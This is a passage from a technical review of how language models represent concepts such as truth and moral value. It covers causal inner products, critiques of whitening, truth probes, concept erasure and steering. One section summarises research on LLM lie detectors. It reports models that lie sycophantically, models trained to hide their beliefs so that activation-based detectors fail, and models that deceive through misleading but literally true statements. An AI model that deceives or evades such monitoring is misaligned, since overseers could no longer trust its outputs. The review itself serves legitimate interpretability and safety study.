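The formula works in the four-word example. The covariance matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The inner product of gender and language is 0, and multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4), which points along the correct writing direction. But if "reine" were missing from the vocabulary because the model splits it into two tokens, gender and language would be correlated among the three remaining words. The formula would then give them a cosine of 0.5, even though the model would read and write both concepts as before.

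The formula implies that r_Z · s_W = ⟨r_Z, r_W⟩, so the causal inner product of two reading directions is also a cross-effect. It is the change in the reading of Z when someone steers W with the matching writing direction at the last layer.

Writing directions need Cov(γ) instead of its inverse. In the example, the writing directions for gender and language are (1, −1) and (0, 1). They are perpendicular under Cov(γ), which is correct because the two concepts are perfectly separable. Under Cov(γ)⁻¹ their cosine is −0.95, so the concepts would look almost like opposites. This mistake is easy to make with the usual truth and moral-value vectors, because they are differences of mean activations and therefore writing directions.

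### Tests in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the estimate in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts: 22 grammatical and semantic relations from a standard set of analogies, four pairs of languages, and word frequency (for example, "bad" and "terrible"). Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs of words, and they averaged the differences within those pairs to get the concept's reading direction.

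They first checked that the directions exist. For each pair of words, they computed the concept's direction from all the other pairs and projected the difference between the left-out pair's vectors onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these differences lined up with the direction much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

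Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product, and the exceptions mostly made sense. Verb forms overlapped with each other, as did languages. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, which is consistent with German capitalising all nouns while French and Spanish follow similar rules.

The ordinary dot product worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, where it also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular. But unlike the causal inner product, it wrongly showed a large overlap between word frequency and many unrelated concepts, and almost none between English–French and either French–German or French–Spanish. In the newer Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not capture meaning, while the causal inner product still did.

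The steering experiment added a multiple of the gender writing direction to the final activation for fifteen prompts whose expected next word was "king". This raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2 and above. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the highest strength made "woman" the most likely next word and "queen" the second most likely.

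The steering experiment adds little evidence beyond the table of inner products. At the last layer, the log-odds between two words are exactly the dot product of the activation with the difference between their unembedding vectors. Adding a vector there changes the log-odds by a fixed amount that anyone can calculate without running the model. Park and colleagues also checked that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the 32,000 tokens, but this check is not independent either. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance between two concepts' values is

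s_Wᵀ Cov(γ) s_Z = r_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ r_Z

which is their causal inner product again.

A test on real text is more informative because the formula doesn't guarantee its result. The French–Spanish direction, which came from pairs of single words, separated the activations of about 200 French Wikipedia passages from those of about 200 Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not.

### The objection that whitening makes everything perpendicular

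The critics mainly addressed a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Park, Choe and colleagues extended the theory from pairs of words to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". They represented each category by a vector, roughly the average of its words' whitened unembedding vectors. They predicted that the vector for "animal" would be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", because going from animals in general to mammals changes the kind of animal but not whether something is an animal. The prediction largely held for more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

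Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on categories that should not have fitted the pattern. One set was emotions. They argued that if joy and sadness are opposites, words for joy should have negative values along the sadness direction, but their values scattered around zero. Another set was five groups of about a hundred random words, one of them starting with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The random groups showed the same right angles as the animal categories, and the animal categories still showed them when the researchers replaced Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

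Golechha and colleagues begin their explanation with a model that has at least as many dimensions as words, in which whitening can make every word exactly perpendicular to every other. They imagine a vocabulary of six letters, call some of them "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and divide the bleggs into three made-up kinds. All the predicted right angles hold for these categories, although the words mean nothing and the model has learned nothing about them.

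Real models have far more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the words perpendicular, but it comes as close as possible on average. It gives the vocabulary the same variance in every direction. If the whitened words have similar lengths, the squared cosine between two of them must then average about 1/d, the same as for random vectors. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so a typical cosine would be about 0.02, whatever the model has learned.

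The objection also applies to the earlier LLaMA-2 results, both to the right angles and to some of the overlaps. Several of the verb concepts share words, such as "accept", which is paired with "accepts" in one list and "accepted" in another. If all whitened word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, two lists that start from the same verbs would have a cosine of 0.5 because they share those vectors. Untrained vectors would therefore produce some of the overlap between verb forms, but not the agreement between left-out word pairs and the rest of their concept, or the separation of French from Spanish text.

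### Park's reply

Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied to an earlier post by the critics, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* (2024), pointing out that the plot of joy and sadness did not use a direction for joy. With directions estimated from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the chance level. It may be positive because both lists contain words for emotions. According to the critics, Park and colleagues also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts make both words more likely, and so need not be opposites under this inner product. The critics replied that they were still concerned about steering, because an engineer who adds the sadness direction would not make joyful words less likely, and would have to steer along the difference between sadness and joy instead.

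Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described several new ones. In one, each category got a random parent in place of its real one. The cosine between the parent and the difference of child and parent was then no longer zero, which Park took as evidence that high dimensionality alone does not explain the result. Lee and colleagues disagree, and the algebra supports them. If the child c and the random parent p are perpendicular, then

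(c − p) · p = −‖p‖²

which cannot be zero. With vectors of equal length the cosine is −0.71. So the near-perpendicularity of random vectors is what makes this baseline differ from zero.

Another baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. "Mammal" then became a random set of words inside a larger random set, and the predicted right angle still appeared. This supports the critics, because a parent's vector is built partly from the child's words, and that overlap is enough to create the right angle. Park then estimated the parent and the child from separate halves of the data. The right angle disappeared for the shuffled words but remained for the real ones.

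The split-data test is good evidence that the model represents mammals as animals, because words not used to estimate the "animal" vector still have the right amount of it. But the test succeeds because the two vectors overlap. c − p is perpendicular to p only if the dot product c · p equals ‖p‖², which is well above zero. The reply therefore defends the claim about hierarchies but does not answer the critics' point about unrelated concepts. Random groups of words would also give a causal inner product near zero, so such a value is no evidence that a model has learned to keep two concepts apart. A value far from zero is informative if it exceeds what shuffled word lists produce.

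The right angles may still be useful to an engineer, even though they are trivial. Steering at the last layer along a whitened direction leaves most other readings nearly unchanged, although the same would be true of a direction for an arbitrary set of words, such as "toaster, penguin, jelly".

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers another explanation of the hierarchies, deriving them from how often words appear near one another in text. It predicts that the main axes of variation separate broad categories before narrow ones, and this holds for both simple word vectors and large language models. The study concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

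### Does the unembedding covariance matter?

If the causal inner product captures something about meaning, it should be useful for more than making concept directions orthogonal. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tried to use it to transfer concept directions from one language to another. They whitened each language's space with the covariance of its unembedding vectors and found the rotation that best aligned the two spaces. They then rotated a concept direction into the target language's space, reversed the whitening, and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the direction extracted in the target language.

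A control experiment replaced each covariance matrix with a fake one that had the same eigenvalues, so it stretched and shrank the space by the same amounts, but along random axes. If the real axes mattered, whitening with the real matrix should have beaten plain rotation more often than whitening with the fake one did. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrix beat plain rotation in 50.3 percent of comparisons and the fake one in 51.0 percent (p = 0.95 for the difference). The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, respectively.

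Neither version of whitening helped, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that the axes of the unembedding covariance carry meaning across languages. It is weaker evidence against the causal inner product itself, because it didn't test whether separable concepts are perpendicular. Acharya and colleagues also added 0.1 to the variance in every direction before inverting the matrix. Where the actual variances are much smaller than 0.1, the result is close to the ordinary dot product, so real and fake whitening would both do almost nothing.

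A more basic problem may be that the transformation did not match the vectors. Acharya and colleagues whitened with the inverse square root of the covariance, which is correct for unembedding vectors. But the paper describes its main concept directions as differences of mean activations, and for those the theory requires Cov(γ), as in the example with a cosine of −0.95. If they applied the whitening to activation differences, the test did not use the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed.

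Another of their findings fits the theory better. In all 17 models, concept directions in the activations had unusually large components along the axes where unembedding vectors vary little. Directions computed from the unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern in the four models tested for this. We would expect such a difference from the equation s = Cov(γ)⁻¹ r, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the components along high-variance axes and enlarges the others.

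### Twenty-eight pairs of languages

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the original method to four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each of the 28 language pairs has a direction, such as English–French. Directions with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular.

Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening alone can produce this, so they focus on the exceptions. Directions for related languages overlapped more than those for unrelated ones, and directions involving German overlapped with the capitalisation direction. The Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, although the researchers deliberately built it without French or Spanish words. Steering along the language directions changed the odds of individual words as expected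 but gave little control over the text the models then generated.

English–French and German–Spanish are at right angles but are not causally separable, because a word cannot be French and Spanish at once. This is another reason not to treat the right angles as evidence of causal separability. The same pattern would appear if the eight languages were points at equal distances from one another. Directions between such points are perpendicular when they share no endpoint and have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 when they share one. Random points in a high-dimensional space also produce this pattern.

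The overlaps between related languages are more interesting, but Marinov and colleagues identify them from the pattern of inner products and do not compare them with a numerical measure of linguistic distance. Some overlaps may come from shared spelling. Many words are spelled the same in Spanish and Portuguese, and each has only one unembedding vector, which can enter the lists for both languages.

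### Applying the method to truth and moral value

The theory covers only a model's last layer and concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. Even "princess" fails this requirement in LLaMA-2, which splits it into "prin" and "cess". Golechha and colleagues point out a more basic problem with truth. "Illinois" makes a sentence about Chicago true and a sentence about Toronto false, so no list of word pairs represents truth in the way that "king" and "queen" represent gender. Directions built from "true" and "false", or "good" and "evil", would describe when the model is likely to output those words, but a model can represent a statement as false without being about to output "false".

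*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies hierarchies without restricting concepts to single tokens. It fits a linear map from the activation for a name such as "Babe Ruth" at an earlier layer to the activation for its category, "baseball player", at a later layer. But a map from a concept to its category does not give an angle between truth and moral value.

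The restriction to the last layer matters because researchers usually find the clearest truth directions in other layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including truthfulness and sycophancy, in which probes and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The theory explains linear directions only at the last layer, and why they are clearest in the middle layers is an open problem. Lee and colleagues show that part of the theory holds at any layer: adding α v to an activation raises its dot product with v by α‖v‖². This connects steering with reading for a single vector, but it does not cover a second concept or the model's output.

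Using a causal inner product for truth and moral value in a middle layer requires several assumptions that are not part of the theory.

The remaining layers would have to act almost linearly on the two concepts. Otherwise, both the effect of a change and the reading direction that matters for the output could differ from prompt to prompt.

The freedom to choose an inner product would also need a new justification in the middle of a network. Most transformers rescale the activation by its ordinary length before each layer uses it. An arbitrary matrix A would change those lengths, so the argument that A leaves the output unchanged does not directly apply, and the ordinary dot product may be better justified there than at the end of the network.

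The assumption about random words is the hardest to justify. A middle layer has no vocabulary to draw from, so the researcher would have to estimate a covariance from activations on a collection of texts, and truth and moral value would have to be uncorrelated in those texts. If the true statements described good deeds more often, the correlation could distort the angle just as the missing word "reine" did. Balanced statements like those about Salk and Booth would prevent this for truth and moral value, but every other concept in the calculation would need the same balance, and the choice of equal variances would still be arbitrary.

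## Testing whether one concept's probe reads another concept

Cosine similarity and causal inner products both depend on the choice of inner product, but a probe test does not, because the probe's weights can change to compensate for any stretching or skewing of the activations. The test also works at any layer.

The researcher scores a truth probe on moral labels and a moral-value probe on truth labels, without retraining either. Both tests are needed because a truth probe can predict moral labels even if the moral-value probe can't predict truth labels.

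Many studies report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards.

### Crossed test sets

The test sentences should include all four combinations of truth and moral value in equal numbers (a crossed, or factorial, design). To see what can happen otherwise, suppose activations have two entries. The first averages 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and the second averages 3 for good acts and −3 for bad ones. Both also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, 90 percent of the true sentences describe good acts and 90 percent of the false ones describe bad acts. The difference of means is then d = (2, 4.8), and the earlier formula w ∝ Σ⁻¹d gives a "truth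 probe" with weights of about (2, 1.13).

| Sentence | Combination | Share of training data | Share of crossed set | How often the probe answers "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Salk developed a polio vaccine. | true, good | 45% | 25% | 99% |
| John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln. | true, bad | 5% | 25% | 27% |
| Jonas Salk developed a smallpox vaccine. | false, good | 5% | 25% | 73% |
| John Wilkes Booth shot George Washington. | false, bad | 45% | 25% | 1% |

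The probe identifies truth with 92 percent accuracy on new sentences with the same mix as the training data. On the crossed set, its accuracy for truth falls to 63 percent, while the same answers predict moral value with 86 percent accuracy. The probe has learned mostly moral value, which was not detectable on the original test set because it contained so few true sentences about bad acts.

Training produces this probe because moral value helps to predict truth in the training data. A probe that used only the first entry would be 84 percent accurate on that data. But truth and moral value have separate entries in these activations, so the cross-reading comes entirely from the choice of sentences. If we train a new probe on crossed data, the weight on the second entry drops to zero, and the probe predicts truth with 84 percent accuracy and moral value at chance. A researcher who finds cross-reading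 should therefore retrain on crossed data before attributing it to the model. Any cross-reading that remains is better evidence that the model's representations overlap.

### Transfer to another dataset

Researchers also use the term "probe transfer" for a different experiment, in which they keep the concept and change the sentences. They might train a truth probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about Spanish words. If the probe succeeds, it tracks something that distinguishes true from false statements in both datasets, which could be truth or how plausible the text is. If it fails, the model may represent truth differently for the two topics, or it may have a shared truth direction that the probe missed because something else predicted the training labels better.

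Neither result shows whether truth is separable from moral value, because a probe could work on every topic and still read moral value, or fail on Spanish words and not read it at all.

The two experiments are more alike when the new dataset reverses a correlation from the old one. If all the true sentences in the new dataset describe bad acts and all the false ones describe good acts, the probe in the example is only 27 percent accurate. Such a dataset contains two of the four combinations of true or false with good or bad. Much of the evidence on truth probes comes from tests of this kind.

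### Truth probes and negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that a small neural network could classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, even on topics outside its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and inserted "not" into the test statements. Accuracy was 81 to 83 percent on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37 to 41 percent on negated facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 statements about companies with negations to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

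Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the training data. They listed many candidates, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". More data can rule out some of these, but researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, which tend to be easy to verify and widely believed.

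One likely candidate is association between the words in a statement. "Paris is in France" is true and links two associated words, while "Paris is in Australia" is false and links two less associated ones. Negation reverses this relation, because "Paris is not in France" is false and "Paris is not in Australia" is true. A dataset with both affirmative and negated statements therefore contains all four combinations of truth and association. Marks and Tegmark measured something similar to association, using the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement. This probability had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

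Marks and Tegmark's probes generalized better when trained on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets where the false statements were more likely, which is evidence that the models represent more than plausibility.

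Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures under negation with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement on a given topic as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the topic's average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so for affirmative statements and points the other way for negated ones, as a direction for association would.

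A difference of means from affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the two shows whether the probe transfers:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe ranks most negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance on them if the two are equally long, and gets them backwards if t_P is longer.

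Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Their classifier, which uses t_G and a direction for negation itself, was 94 percent accurate on topics outside the training data, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same affirmative and negated statements. On statements joined by "and" or "or", it was 75 percent accurate, compared with 70 percent for logistic regression. On 104 clear-cut answers in role-played situations, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, it was 95 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression.

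### Layers, model size and harder statements

The two-dimensional account seems to describe only one stage of the model's computation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on that dataset. But on negated statements their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they transferred well only in the middle layers.

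The lengths of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. At later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Testing a truth probe at a single layer could therefore show reversal, chance performance or success in the same model, depending on the layer.

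Model size also affects transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements work on negated ones, across six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Transfer also gets worse as statements require more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities, as well as arithmetic with up to three operations. Truth became readable in later layers for these tasks than for simple facts, and probes trained on simple facts did not transfer well to them.

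### Different kinds of truth

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model had answered a question correctly, using seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets, but those trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject. A probe trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh still did much worse than one trained on the seventh.

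In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their probes transferred well among statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in an "ethical" sense (in practice, statements describing acceptable behaviour). The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

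A probe trained on all the datasets at once did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions and that training on one dataset fails to find them. Failed transfer between two datasets therefore does not rule out a direction that works on both. But such a direction need not be a single truth feature in the model. If each dataset had its own truth direction, perpendicular to the others, their sum could also work on all of them. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. Success on a dataset left out of training is stronger evidence of a shared feature.

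Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the angle between probes when they measured it with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the probe trained on the test dataset's own kind of statement is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate with it must do well too. The result is a good reason to prefer this measure when comparing probes, but it does not independently explain why some probes transfer.

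### Tests that reverse a correlation

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on what truth probes read. They instructed models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested whether probes could separate the characters' false answers from true ones. In the first version of the test, the models gave the true answers as ordinary assistants, under different instructions, so a probe could succeed by reading the instructions alone. In the second, both the true and false answers followed the instruction to play the character.

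Three further datasets reversed other correlations. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more probable. In the belief test, the character privately held the false belief. In the compliance test, only the wrong answer obeyed a formatting rule. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

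| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and Spanish words | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
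| Statements plus true answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes scored well in the first column, but all except one scored below chance on compliance. The exception, in the fourth row, shows why a reversed dataset can't replace a fully crossed one. It scored 0.956 on compliance, but a probe that detected disobedience but not truth would also score close to 1. This probe also ranked answers the wrong way round in two of the other tests, so its compliance score is poor evidence that it reads truth.

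The last row gives results for the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves. Its training data included questions with instructions to give a wrong answer, so its success on compliance is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 for characters absent from its training data is more impressive, although true answers go against the instructions there too. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed datasets but scored 0.171 when the true and false answers followed the same instruction.

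That probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026). Across 31 models, the probe and three other lie detectors worked better in more capable models when a prompt had induced the lie. But the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had learned in training to hide their beliefs. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a statement can mislead without being false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive this way.

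These results mean that crossing truth and moral value is necessary but not sufficient for testing whether a probe reads one and not the other. If the true sentences in a crossed set were also more probable or more obedient, a probe could track probability or obedience and still appear to read truth and ignore moral value.

### What probe accuracy leaves open

A probe can use information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when buying shares. Similarly, a truth probe might read moral value from a part of the activation that has no effect on the model's moral judgments.

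Ying and colleagues found some evidence of such a gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average. Steering along their general truth direction, which classified well across all kinds of truth, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, so the results do not show that the model never uses the general direction.

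Many different probes can also fit the same data equally well. If activations have 4,096 entries and the training set has 200 sentences, infinitely many sets of weights will usually classify every sentence correctly. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other, and each classified truth well across the datasets. So if one truth probe doesn't respond to moral value, another still might. Researchers can partly address this by repeating the test with different training samples and methods and reporting the range of results.

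A probe may also fail to transfer simply because activations for different topics have different averages. It can then rank the statements within each topic correctly and still call nearly all the statements on one topic true. Bürger and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their tests by subtracting each topic's average. Computing AUROC separately for each dataset also avoids it.

### Control tasks

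If a probe can fit almost any labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this flexibility with random labels. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

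A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 percent accurate on the random ones. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real labels, at 97.3 percent, but reached 92.8 percent on the random ones. The network's high accuracy on the real labels is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the activations represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of interventions.

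A high score on random labels does not always mean that the probe is too flexible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contain nothing relevant to random labels. Activations carry information about which word the model is processing, and a probe can use it to look up that word's random label.

A better control for cross-reading keeps the suspected confounder and randomizes everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for probes that predicted whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead the model to the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded by reading position alone. For the control, they shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved the relationship between position and label. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by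 an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

To apply this control to truth and moral value, a researcher can shuffle the truth labels separately among the good sentences and among the bad ones. In the invented example, a probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only moral value, and it is 90 percent accurate on data with the original mix. The probe trained on the real labels is 92 percent accurate, so truth added only 2 percentage points. This control is useful when there are too few unusual sentences, such as true ones about bad acts, to build a good crossed test set.

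### Erasing one concept before reading the other

A stricter test removes truth from the activations and then trains a new probe for moral value. It asks whether the activations contain information about moral value beyond what they share with truth. Ying and colleagues used an erasure method called LEACE, which for a concept with two values amounts to

x ← x − [w · (x − μ)] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

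where μ is the average activation, Σ the overall covariance, and d the difference of means for truth. Afterwards true and false sentences have the same average activation, so on the data used for erasure no linear probe can predict truth better than a constant guess. The method also changes the activations as little as possible.

After Bürger and colleagues removed both of their "truth directions", a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. Removing a single published direction is therefore not enough, and a researcher has to confirm that a new probe can no longer read truth before testing moral value.

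In the invented example, erasing truth with crossed data removes the first entry, and a probe can still read moral value with 99.9 percent accuracy. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. When they erased one kind of truth, such as fictional truth, new probes for the other kinds still classified their own datasets perfectly, so each kind had information of its own. Some of these probes no longer transferred to other datasets.

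Correlated labels make the result much harder to interpret. If 90 percent of true sentences describe good acts and 90 percent of false ones describe bad acts, a probe that reads moral value perfectly can predict truth with 90 percent accuracy. Erasing truth from such data must therefore damage information about moral value, however the model represents the two. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) makes the general point that perfectly erasing a concept is incompatible with perfectly preserving other information that statistically depends on it.

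In the invented example, if we fit the erasure on the correlated data and then train new probes on the crossed set, accuracy for moral value falls from 99.9 to 79 percent, even though truth and moral value have separate entries. The probes can still read truth with 69 percent accuracy, because the erasure equalized the averages only for the original mix of sentences. A drop in moral-value accuracy is therefore evidence of shared representation only if the erasure data were balanced.

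Good accuracy after erasure is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the erasure left the model's representation of moral value intact. A model can encode moral value in several places, so a probe may still read it from one place after the erasure has damaged another. The model's own moral judgments might depend on the damaged part.

Linear erasure also leaves information that nonlinear methods can recover. In their main example, Simai and colleagues aim to remove gender from a model's representations of short biographies while keeping profession readable. They warn that a nonlinear probe can readily recover gender after linear erasure. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use information about truth when every linear probe for it fails.

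## Moving one direction while reading another

A probe may read information that the model doesn't use, so the researcher also has to shift the activations along the truth direction while the model runs and measure how much the reading along the moral value direction changes.

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating in advance which quantity an experiment estimates and which interventions it covers. "Truth is separable from moral value" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "If we add the truth direction once at layer 15, the log-odds that the model calls an act good change by less than 0.1, on average over 400 crossed sentences."

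### Choosing the intervention and the dose

Researchers can steer along a direction to learn what happens when the model represents a statement as truer or falser than before, or ablate the direction to learn what happens when the model loses the information along it. In both cases, they have to decide how far to move the activations.

Activation lengths differ between models and between layers, so adding a vector of length 10 can be a small change in one layer and a large one in another. The size of the added vector should therefore be a multiple of some quantity measured from the model's activations on ordinary text. For a difference of means between true and false sentences, the natural unit is the difference vector itself, because adding it once moves the average activation for false sentences to the average for true ones.

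Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used another unit in a study of how a chat model represents the characters it plays. Their directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call each of these vectors, together with the number that multiplies it, a feature. Danilov and colleagues steered with

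x ← x + α m d

where d is the feature's vector, m the largest value the feature reached in their dataset, and α either 2 or −2. They chose these fairly strong doses to make the effects on the model's writing easy to judge.

Ablation has a dose too, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, they set it to

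a(λ) = m + λ (a − a′) / 2

With λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, with λ = −1 it takes the value it has on the paired statement, and with λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero, a common form of ablation, gives λ = −2, which moves the activation further in the "false" direction than the false statement does. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, setting it to zero gives λ = 0 and removes the signal exactly.

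The same problem arises when a researcher ablates a concept direction by setting the projection onto it to zero. Zero is neutral only if the average projections of true and false sentences lie equally far from it on opposite sides. Otherwise, the midpoint between the two averages is a better value.

Researchers should also test both adding and subtracting the direction, because any strong push can change a reading. Suppose adding the truth direction raises the reading of moral value by 0.8, and subtracting it raises the reading by 0.2. The part of the effect that depends on the sign is (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. The other 0.5 appears with either sign, perhaps because disrupting the model tends to raise the moral value reading for every input. A researcher who only added the direction would have attributed all 0.8 to truth.

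### Choosing the reading

The simplest way to read moral value is to project the activation onto the moral-value direction. At the layer of the intervention, this projection changes by the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the dose, which the researcher already knows, so the projection has to be measured at a later layer. Moral value may have a different direction there, so the researcher must extract it again from that layer's activations.

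A probe at a later layer can separate moral value from other things that vary with it. But steering may produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data, and the probe's output may then be meaningless.

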